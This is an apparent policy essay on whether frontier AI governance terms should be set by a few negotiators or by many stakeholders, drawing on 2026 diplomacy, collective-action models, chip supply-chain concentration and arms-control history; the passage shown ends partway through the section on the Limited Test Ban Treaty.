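# Who should settle the terms for frontier AI: a few negotiators or many stakeholders?

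## What are the two kinds of settlement, and what is in dispute?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems. Governments now have to decide who may build or use them, under what limits, and who checks compliance. A settlement is an agreed set of terms on these questions. A few leaders, officials and company heads could negotiate one among themselves and present it to everyone else afterwards, or many states could work one out together, with firms, experts and civil-society groups taking part. People disagree about which route could produce terms that hold, and about whom the people who set them would answer to.

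Three processes from 2026 illustrate the options. In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 6 and 7 July, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Only the accord contains terms, while the other two are forums that might later produce them.

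Many researchers use "super intelligence" (SI), the term in these names, to mean a machine that far surpasses human beings. Since September 2026, the US administration has used it for what others call AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes an executive order that makes this usage official wherever the law allows, with a federal definition to follow within 60 days.

### The forms a settlement can take

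In an elite-negotiated settlement, a few leaders, officials or company heads set the terms, usually in private, and others learn of them later. The negotiators may represent governments, companies or both.

"Minilateral" is a narrower word. The political economist Miles Kahler coined it in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím made it popular in 2009. Naím wanted diplomats to give up on agreement among nearly 200 countries and to convene "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". In this sense, a minilateral negotiation is one among the few states thought necessary to solve a problem, and there may be as few as two. Current usage is looser. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026) applies the word to small groups of countries or organisations, which would include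 the White House accord. Naím's sense is more useful because the looser one conflates the size of a group with the kind of members it has.

A multilateral negotiation involves many states, each represented by its government. In the UN General Assembly, they all have equal standing, whether or not they have an AI industry.

A multi-stakeholder process adds firms, experts and civil-society groups to the governments. Practitioners disagree about whether every group must take part on an equal footing or whether governments need only consult the others before they decide. The label is flattering, and *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* warns that a broad range of processes have adopted it, some of them neither open nor participatory. A body can include non-state actors and still leave out the people most likely to object. The AI for Good Global Commission, a UN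 body launched in July 2026, has more than 40 members, among them heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. It has no members from civil society or universities, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, and critics protested in an open letter.

Two things therefore vary independently: how many take part, and whether anyone other than governments does.

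| | Governments only | Governments with non-state actors |
|---|---|---|
| **Few** | US–China dialogue | White House accord (one government, six companies) |
| **Many** | The General Assembly resolution that created the UN Global Dialogue | The Global Dialogue itself |

The number of parties to a settlement doesn't determine who they are or whether they meet in secret, although much of the argument about AI treats "few" as if it meant governments behind closed doors and "many" as if it meant an open meeting with everyone present. The top right and bottom left cells are exceptions to that pattern. Two governments can also negotiate in the open and put the result to their legislatures, and a handful of delegates in a side room may have worded a text that 193 states adopt.

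### What it would take to succeed

Whether a settlement is feasible depends on four tests, and it can pass some while failing others.

The negotiators have to agree on a text. After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that none of the written statements after the talks contained the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent referring in one interview first to "any military decisions" and then to "no major military operation". Those are very different promises, and without a text outsiders cannot tell which one the leaders made.

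Next, each negotiator's own side has to approve the terms, which is called ratification. This can be formal, as when a legislature votes, or informal, as when the departments and companies that must carry out the terms go along with them. Informal approval can be hard to get even inside one administration. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent afterwards had to play down differences between the Treasury and Commerce over chip policy, which he himself had made public. A president who promised Beijing something on chips would be committing officials who disagree with one another.

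The parties then have to keep to the terms. This depends heavily on verification, the means by which each party checks that the others are complying. A government that signs for its country can also depend on firms to deliver what it promised. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI.

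Finally, the settlement has to last through changes in government and technology. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. He was speaking of relations in general. But he had two years left in office, and an arrangement that depends on the two men's rapport may not last after they leave power.

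The four tests do not guarantee accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that publishes a safety report has explained itself, but it is accountable only if somebody can question the report and impose consequences for a bad answer. A pact between two presidents could be agreed, approved, obeyed and durable even if no court, parliament or foreign government had any power to question it. Conversely, a forum of 170 states can question everyone without producing any rules to obey.

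### The three positions

The case for a small negotiation starts with the concentration of AI companies and money in two countries. Chatham House reports private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and puts China's AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion; together they outspend the rest of the world. A global approach to the risks of AI has little hope unless Washington and Beijing work together, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In the language of negotiation, the two governments are necessary parties, meaning actors whose refusal would defeat the purpose of a given term. If they have authority over most of the developers, including a hundred more governments would raise more objections while adding very little control over the technology.

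Writers who favour a US–China deal differ over what would hold it together. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint is rational only for a side confident enough that its rival is restrained too. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, relies on pressure. He argues that China will never accept a deal on the pace of development that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. The China analyst Bill Bishop makes a more limited proposal in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which he drafted with an AI model and doubts will come about. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng would lead a permanent channel with quarterly meetings in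 a neutral country. They would discuss only dangers that neither country can fend off alone, such as accidental nuclear escalation or an engineered biological catastrophe, and would later open successful norms to other states.

The opposing view was expressed most clearly in Geneva, where Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said that AI is too consequential to be shaped by a few, according to the paraphrase in Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The UN's case for the Dialogue, as reported in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), is that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. In response, the UN gave every government an equal seat and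 invited written submissions from everyone else.

In more than 1,500 submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. The respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent world opinion. Still, the difference suggests that even a large assembly of governments alone would set a different agenda from one that included the other groups.

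UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in September that power was passing from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", and that the danger lay in technology without accountability, as Mint reported in *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. But in the same address he urged the United States and China to open talks like those between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. He evidently sees no conflict between talks limited to two powers and the broad process.

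The UN's own leaders acknowledge that the broad process is difficult. Stokel-Walker reported that at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over the rules. She replied that finding agreement among 193 member states was "not only not easy, but this is also almost impossible". The deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the present political climate. But in the same week Baerbock said that countries need not wait for all 193 and could move ahead in coalitions, as others had on climate change and human rights, according to Donmez (2026) in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*.

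These concessions narrow the dispute. Advocates of a small negotiation mostly argue about what can be agreed and enforced, while advocates of a broad one mostly argue about who is entitled to decide, so each side can accept much of the other's evidence without changing its mind.

A third group denies that a binding deal is on offer, and some of its members do not want one. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His technology adviser Michael Kratsios had used nearly the same words at the New Delhi summit in February, as AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Still, the administration seems willing to agree to texts as long as they do not bind it and no outside body supervises it. At the New Delhi summit, the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations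 in endorsing a declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Within days of Trump's UN speech, his administration had agreed to the dialogue with China and signed the accord with the six companies.

Others might welcome a binding deal but think it out of reach. Chatham House, writing before the September agreements, judged binding international coordination "difficult, if not impossible" under current conditions. It argued that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves). It thought a durable system might come only after a crisis had made inaction worse than coordination. The September agreements are consistent with this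 view, since neither is binding. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, also saw inspection as an obstacle. He argued on Fox News that there had been ways to check on the Soviet Union, but that with China on AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported.

Different events would overturn the claims "not wanted" and "not possible." An election or a serious accident could suddenly change what Washington wants, but neither would make a training run any easier to inspect.

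Doubters of both sorts can still support more limited cooperation. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* argues that companies cannot slow down because of rival companies, and countries cannot because of rival countries, but it rates a channel for reporting serious AI incidents as the most feasible form of cooperation. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) warns against any package deal and would settle for mutual visibility, in which each government knows enough about the other's fears and its response to them to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

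## How many parties would have to agree?

A few actors control most of frontier AI. Whether a deal among them would work depends on its purpose and on how much damage an outsider could do by ignoring it. Economists have studied the same problem in fisheries, pollution and disease, and their models can be used to count the actors whose agreement matters.

### Small groups and free riders

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) makes the best-known argument for small groups. Olson wrote about collective goods, which benefit every member of a group, including those who didn't help pay for them. Each member would therefore like the others to pay. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so a self-interested member keeps its money and the group may never get the good. In a small group, a member may receive so large a share of the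 benefit that paying is worthwhile even if nobody else does.

Olson thought inequality within the group also helps, because a member with much more at stake than the rest may pay for everyone. A government that expected to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks might fund defences that also protected other countries, which would then have little reason to contribute.

The sociologist Oliver (2014) quotes a summary of Olson's conclusion, "large groups will fail; small groups may succeed", and disputes it. She cites empirical research and points out that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. Both arguments can be right, because Olson's is about what a typical member will do, while Oliver's allows for a few unusually willing or wealthy members. A group of a hundred is more likely to contain such members than a group of five.

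Neither argument establishes how many parties would have to agree, but the economist Thomas Schelling offered a way to find the number. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), he began with hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. He then considered groups in which each member does better by avoiding restraint, whatever the others choose, but gains when others restrain themselves. For such a group, he defined k as the smallest number of members who would be better off restraining themselves than if nobody did, even if the rest did not join them.

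Suppose ten AI developers could each adopt a safety limit. A developer that adopts it loses 3 units but gives 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself. If m developers adopt the limit, each of them ends up with m − 3 units and each of the others with m.

| Developers that adopt the limit | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
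| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | – |

A developer acting alone loses 2. If three act together they break even, and if four do, each gains 1, so k is 4. The six that stay out gain 4 each.

The economist Scott Barrett has modelled treaties as a three-stage game, which *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum, summarises. Countries first decide whether to join, the members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, and the outsiders decide last. The model predicts that exactly k countries will join, which is four in the example. If one of the four developers left, the other three would gain nothing from the limit and would drop it. The payoff to the one that left would fall from 1 to 0, so it stays. A fifth developer would get 4 by staying out and only 2 by joining, so it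 doesn't join. Every member would still prefer to be one of the six outsiders, and the developers may quarrel for a long time over which four have to join.

A stable group may still leave most of the problem unsolved. Each developer that shows restraint gives up 3 units and produces 10 across the industry, a net gain of 7, so four developers produce 28 of the 70 units available. If restraint gave each developer 2 units instead of 1, two developers could sustain an agreement, but they would secure only a fifth of the possible gain. In this model, as each act of restraint becomes more valuable, the stable group shrinks and captures a smaller share of the possible gain.

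The example also assumes that outsiders only enjoy the benefit, but Schelling saw that they can also destroy it. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, whalers who hold back will gain nothing, however many they are, because the others catch what they leave. Ships that use a lighthouse for free do no harm, so a group that wants one needs only enough members to share the cost.

AI developers compete for customers, so a limit on development has something in common with a limit on whaling. Suppose each developer outside the agreement takes half a unit of business from each one inside. In the group of ten, k rises from 4 to 6. If ten more developers enter the market, k rises to 9. New entrants can therefore raise the number of parties needed even if no member changes its mind.

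Governments deal with each other repeatedly, not just once as assumed so far, so they can reward cooperation and punish cheating. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that neighbouring countries find it easier to manage shared resources partly for this reason and partly because there are few of them. He also sees a "huge qualitative difference" between such dilemmas with two players and with three. One likely reason is that retaliation becomes less precise. If one of two governments cheats on a deal, the other can stop complying and hurt only the cheat, but in a deal among three it would also hurt the government that kept its word.

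No outside authority can reliably enforce a treaty between states, so compliance depends on retaliation, reputation and the members' own interests. This gives a US–China agreement an advantage, but how much the agreement would achieve if others ignored it is a separate question.

### When one refusal is enough

Now suppose the ten developers want to keep one dangerous capability from existing anywhere. Each gains 10 if all of them hold back, and nothing if even one goes ahead. Each developer that holds back still loses 3. The net gain is therefore 7 each if all ten hold back, but if only nine do, those nine lose 3 each. So k is now 10, and the only worthwhile agreement includes all ten.

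Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* applies it to infectious disease, where success "hinges on the country that does the least". Within a country, vaccinating five-sixths of the people is enough to stop a disease that one infected person would pass to six others in a population without immunity. But every country where the disease is endemic has to reach its threshold, because the disease can return from any country that fails.

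A weakest-link agreement needs more members than the first kind, but each member has less reason to cheat. Under the original numbers, a developer that abandoned a limit shared by all ten would have gone from 7 to 9, whereas here it would go from 7 to 0. The harder problem is getting developers to trust each other enough to join. A developer can avoid a possible loss of 3 by refusing at the start, so it needs to think it at least 30% likely that all nine others will hold back. If it judges each of them separately, it needs about 87% confidence in every one, compared with 30% if it had only one rival. Verification therefore matters more as the group grows, even when nobody wants to cheat.

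Barrett shows that mutual confidence may still not be enough. The last country to eliminate a disease benefits the whole world but counts only its own share of the benefit. That share may even have shrunk, because success elsewhere means fewer infections reach it. Similarly, if one of the ten developers would gain only 2 from success, it would refuse, since restraint costs 3, and the other nine would lose 7 each. They could solve the problem by paying it slightly more than 1 unit, if they could agree on who should pay.

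Barrett calculated that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were about 90 times the costs, but the World Health Organization approved the initial budget by a margin of only two votes. For the first seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

AI adds a further difficulty because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. According to the Ruhr University Bochum slides, an uncertain threshold turns a coordination problem back into a free-rider problem. If developers knew that a particular model would cause a catastrophe, each would have a strong reason to stop short of it, but when they only suspect that the danger lies somewhere ahead, each can hope that its own next model is still safe.

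### The arithmetic of unanimity

Each additional party that must agree adds another chance of refusal. If each party has a 90% chance of accepting a text and decides independently, the chance that all of them accept is 81% with two parties, 59% with five, and only 12% with twenty. For twenty parties to have an even chance of unanimity, each would need to be about 97% likely to accept.

If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had the same 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the odds of unanimous agreement would be roughly one in 680 million. But the General Assembly regularly adopts texts without a vote. The calculation is wrong to assume independence, because governments watch each other, bargain with each other and react to the same events. In the extreme case where twenty governments always decide alike, their chance of unanimous agreement is 90%, the same as for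 one.

A government that would hesitate to sign first may sign once its main rivals have, but a single refusal by a major power can remove the pressure on others to accept. If agreement must be unanimous, any government can also threaten to withhold its signature to get something in return, even if it likes the text. So the true odds for twenty parties could be well above 12% or somewhat below it.

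Side payments can bring in a reluctant party. If an agreement produces an overall gain, the members can in principle divide it so that everyone ends up better off. Barrett warns that dividing the gain is easier than enforcing the agreement. Where no one can enforce it, payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation the parties can sustain, because someone also has to ensure that the payments continue. He observes that under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the hard part became getting rich countries to pay poor ones.

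Negotiators can also link one issue to another, for example by offering trade or technology only to countries that accept safety rules. In theory, this can change governments' incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linkage at best creates a coordination game, in which each country's best choice is to do what the others do. That makes broad participation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each country loses trade with whichever group it stays out of, so joining is worthwhile only if enough others have joined. The order in which governments commit may then matter more than the total number.

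### Wider membership and weaker terms

Drafters can also improve the odds by taking out whatever anyone objects to, which helps explain how 193 states can adopt a text together. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in 1998 that an agreement that takes in many states from the start, including reluctant ones, tends to require less of all of them. Their alternative was to begin with the states that want the most cooperation and admit others in stages.

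Suppose five governments would accept at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 outside inspections of their AI laboratories each year. A single rule acceptable to all five allows 2 inspections per country, or 10 in total. If the three most willing governments negotiate alone, they can agree on 6 each, which produces more inspections overall (18). The other two can join later if they come to accept that standard.

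Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If policies could differ, each of the five governments could promise as many inspections as it was willing to accept, for a total of 30. The reluctant governments would add inspections without reducing the number the others promised.

Gilligan's solution suits terms whose value in one country doesn't depend much on what other countries do. An inspection that finds a security flaw in one laboratory is useful even if a foreign laboratory isn't inspected. A limit on development is harder to vary between countries, because the country with the loosest limit would gain customers and perhaps military advantages. Governments with stricter limits would then come under pressure to relax them. In a weakest-link problem, varying the levels doesn't help if one of them is too low.

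AI policy already contains some of the variety that Gilligan had in mind. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. Turbov found that the bodies pursue similar priorities by different means, although he had expected geopolitical rivalry to have split them. On transparency, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who must authorise AI-assisted decisions, whereas the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN wants citizens to learn when AI has affected a decision about them. Turbov argues that governments can use this "functional equivalence" to cooperate without writing identical rules.

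His evidence is stronger for agreement on aims than for agreement on restraint. Most governments can endorse accountability or data protection with little sacrifice, and a shared priority in a policy document doesn't oblige anyone to give up a model that a rival might build. Still, the evidence suggests that broad membership is less of a problem where countries can choose their own methods.

Naím proposed minilateralism to try to avoid the trade-off by choosing the members to fit the problem. The right number may differ for trade, disease and nuclear weapons. Kahler had used the term to describe how great powers managed large post-war institutions by cooperating among themselves within them. On his account, a small group can operate within a large organisation, and having many members need not make cooperation impossible.

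Naím's rule of convening the smallest group with the largest possible impact doesn't suit every problem, because a large impact is sometimes not enough. Countries responsible for 90% of greenhouse gas emissions could deal with most of the world's emissions by themselves. But an agreement to withhold a capability among developers responsible for 90% of the most capable AI models might prevent nothing if one of the remaining developers published a model with that capability.

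### Who controls the models and the chips?

For frontier AI, the United States and China would have to agree first, followed by the leading developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought that international rules could concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because leading models needed enormous data centres that very few companies could pay for. He expected the cost of the largest training runs to rise from billions of dollars to tens of billions, which would put them beyond any university, start-up or open-source group.

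The chips come from an even smaller group. At many steps in the supply chain, Belfield counted only 1 to 3 companies. He compared these with goods that have both civilian and military uses and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, controls to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, so by this measure the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The clearest example is the Dutch company ASML, which was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*).

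According to Belfield, the crucial suppliers are in five jurisdictions (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea). He estimated that a basic registry of leading AI chips could work with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Leading AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, and they are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

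Adding China to the five suppliers gives six governments. If each had an independent 90% chance of accepting a deal, the chance that all six would accept is 53%. If the deal also needed separate consent from ten companies with the same odds, the chance would fall to 19%. These figures are illustrations, not predictions. Negotiators can keep the number of parties near six if governments can make their companies comply, but it rises towards sixteen if each company can refuse.

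Companies may be easier to bind than states. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that firms are subject to domestic law, and that even countries far behind in the technology can impose billion-dollar fines on a multinational such as Google. Even a government without a frontier developer of its own can therefore influence AI companies by controlling access to its market. The other parties could reach an agreement without that government, but it might punish a company that broke the agreement, or impose conflicting rules.

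Which parties must agree also depends on how the terms are enforced. The five suppliers could agree among themselves to restrict China's access to leading chips, and would need China's agreement only if they wanted it to accept a limit voluntarily. Chip controls would no longer substitute for China's consent if it could smuggle in or make enough chips. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away. Emery-Xu and colleagues were more guarded, noting that control over computing power might depend on China not developing its own production.

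Using export controls this way could weaken the power that a concentrated supply chain gives its owners. Belfield acknowledged that the controls give excluded countries a reason to smuggle chips, build their own supply chains and find methods that need less computing power. Those developments would increase the number of parties that have to agree.

### How long would the number stay small?

Besides chips, developers need algorithms and data, both of which Emery-Xu and colleagues described as easy to copy, share and steal. They considered the ability to write leading algorithms fairly widespread, and said that rivals could often replicate an AI achievement within months or sooner. They cited BLOOM, which the company Hugging Face released to compete with OpenAI's GPT-3, as an example of an open alternative to a leading closed model.

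Belfield's case also assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more computing power. He wrote that his case would be much weaker if developers found significantly better algorithms or learned to spread training across many smaller sites.

Better algorithms let the leading companies build more capable models with their existing chips, and they let everyone else reach an older level of capability for less money. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the computing cost of many frontier applications at around $100 million in 2024. If the cost of reaching the same capability halved every year, it would be about $3 million after five years and less than $1 million after seven. If it fell tenfold each year, it would reach $1 million in two years. Dozens and then thousands of organisations could become able to build what had once been a frontier model, even if the frontier itself remained just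 as expensive.

A limit on development could therefore apply either to whatever is most advanced at the time or to a particular capability that governments consider dangerous. Belfield prefers the first kind. He describes rules that apply above a threshold of training computation, which rises over time so that the rules only ever cover a few systems. Raising the threshold keeps the number of parties small by releasing older capabilities from the rules.

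That release could be large. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much computation in training as GPT-2, and a model in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Nobody would then need to regulate a training run the size of GPT-4's as a frontier system. But if models of a certain size turned out to be useful for building biological weapons, they would remain useful for that however far the frontier had moved.

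How long a small agreement could delay frontier AI depends on how far the followers are behind the leaders. If the main developers stopped for two years and the next group was six months behind, that group might catch up long before the pause ended. Catching up might take longer than six months, since the followers would no longer have the leaders' newest work to imitate and might need chips that the leaders' governments control. Still, an agreement meant to last much longer than the followers' lag has to include them or deny them something essential, such as chips.

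Open-weight models make the delay matter to far more people. A company that runs a model on its own computers and gives customers online access can monitor them and cut them off. It can't recall a model once others have copied the weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a case for offering the most advanced AI only through such online access, but governments would have to establish that practice before the technology spread. Running a model costs much less than training one, as little as a few cents per use by their account, so many more actors can use it than could have built it.

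Turbov has the strongest argument here against a purely US–China approach. He wrote in July 2026 that states lose some control over security when capable AI runs on consumer hardware and cyberattacks need only modest infrastructure. Non-state groups can then pose threats that once required a government. He concludes that many institutions should share the response.

An agreement doesn't need the signature of everyone who could misuse a model, however, because criminals won't join one and governments can prosecute them without their consent. Before publication, the necessary parties are the developers able to publish such a model and the governments that can stop them. As soon as a developer publishes one, the number can rise sharply, because the necessary parties then include every government whose territory could provide a safe base for misuse.

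The number of parties needed might also shrink. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that powerful AI could help its owner make further discoveries, while exclusive data and a large customer base could make it harder for others to catch up. Copying a leading model would then take longer. A limit on frontier AI might need the agreement of only one or two developers, although they would also have more power to reject it. The lead at the top can widen even as older levels of capability become cheaper to reach, which would make an agreement on the most advanced systems simpler and an agreement on the misuse of older ones harder.

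### The number depends on the term

Of the likely proposals, a hotline for reporting AI incidents is the closest to Schelling's lighthouse. If its purpose is to stop Washington and Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack, those two governments can create it alone. They would need their developers to tell them about incidents, but the hotline would be no less useful if a third country stayed out. Others could join later with little disadvantage to the founders.

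Sharing the benefits of AI requires at least one giver and one willing recipient. A government could fund access to computing power abroad without waiting for its rivals, much as the largest member of a group, in Olson's account, might pay for a good that others enjoy. A promise of comparable access for every country is harder to keep, because it requires enough money, chips and models for all of them and would probably depend on several suppliers. Each recipient would also need to agree to the terms for itself.

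The table lists the necessary parties to four kinds of term. The company figure is Belfield's from 2024.

| Type of term | Necessary parties | Rough number | Effect of one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident hotline | Both governments, with developers that report incidents to them | 2 governments | Either government can end it; a silent developer leaves a gap |
| Limit on frontier development | The United States and China; the leading companies, unless their governments can bind them; chip suppliers, if enforcement relies on hardware | 2 to 6 governments and up to 10 companies, more if costs fall and the limit stays fixed | The developer that continues can take business from the rest and may destroy the benefit |
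| Preventing misuse of open-weight models | Before release, every developer able to publish a model with the dangerous capability, and its government; after release, every government where people could safely misuse it | Few at first, then potentially most states | One publication can defeat the limit; one lax government can shelter misuse |
| Sharing of benefits | At least one supplier of money, chips or models, and each recipient for its own share | 2 to begin; many for worldwide access | A recipient mainly affects itself; a major supplier reduces what others can receive |

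## What has small-group arms control achieved?

For a century, governments have tried to limit dangerous weapons by negotiating among the few states that possessed them. Negotiators produced a naval treaty in three months at one conference and finished a nuclear test ban in ten days at another, but a plan to control the atomic bomb failed. These cases are the closest historical evidence for what a US–China deal on frontier AI could achieve, although several took longer and involved more governments than short accounts suggest.

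### Battleships and the atomic bomb

After the First World War, the United States and Japan went on building battleships, and Britain felt obliged to keep up. The US government called a conference in Washington, which ran from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. Nine countries attended because the agenda also covered China, but the three main naval powers played the decisive roles, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). France and Italy also signed the naval treaty, since Britain did not want to be the only European power with limits on its navy. Germany and Soviet Russia were not invited.

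US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes made his main offer publicly, in his opening speech. He proposed a ten-year halt to battleship construction and a fixed ratio of 10:10:6 between American, British and Japanese tonnage. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States finally gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. All three wanted relief from the expense. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of interwar agreements, found that economic self-interest did at least as much as the desire for peace to bring about naval limits.

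Japan's navy believed it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and Hughes was offering 60%. Without Tokyo's knowledge, American code-breakers had read the Japanese government's instructions, according to the U.S. Army, and knew the lowest ratio it would accept. Kato Tomosaburo, the admiral who led the Japanese delegation, overruled his own officers and took the 60% in return for a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study, Kato, Hughes and their British counterpart all compromised beyond their instructions and then persuaded their governments to accept the result. Delegates with less standing at home could hardly have done so.

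The treaty created no inspectors, and the study found no sign that the negotiators had considered them. Each navy could follow the others' shipbuilding through ordinary intelligence, because a battleship takes years to build and looks nothing like a merchant ship. Competition moved to cruisers and submarines, whose total tonnage the treaty didn't limit. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* recounts that by then a younger, more militant faction of naval officers had prevailed over Kato's policy, and military zealots had assassinated several politicians they thought too weak.

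The Baruch Plan failed even though only two governments had to agree to it. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and only the Soviet Union could defeat a scheme to control them by refusing to join. The two negotiated in a United Nations commission of 12 members. A US committee had already proposed that a UN authority own all uranium mines and dangerous facilities, because its experts thought inspection alone would not be enough. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, changed the proposal to leave mining to private industry and added punishments that no Security Council member could veto. The committee had deliberately avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office.

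The order of the steps was also a problem. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States gave up little in the early stages and could have abandoned the process with little loss. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed roughly the reverse. Governments would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators. In December, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for Baruch's proposals while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet Union could still block the proposals with its veto in the Security Council.

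Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined". By mid-1946 the US administration had lost any hope it once had and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, forty years later, as certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American ones. Cables in the same collection show that Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection in November 1946. He probably risked little by this, since he had no reason to expect a treaty. A smaller commission, or one with different members, would have faced the same two governments and their bomb programmes.

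### The test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the usual example of rapid diplomacy among a few powers. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a text ten days later. But their governments had been discussing a test ban since October 1958, and had been stuck on inspection for most of that time. A ban on all tests required some way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. By early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would allow three at most.

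The negotiators eventually left out underground tests. Ground stations, aircraft and satellites could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water from a distance, so neither side had to admit inspectors. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both leaders a reason to show that they could cooperate, and radioactive fallout had turned public opinion against testing.

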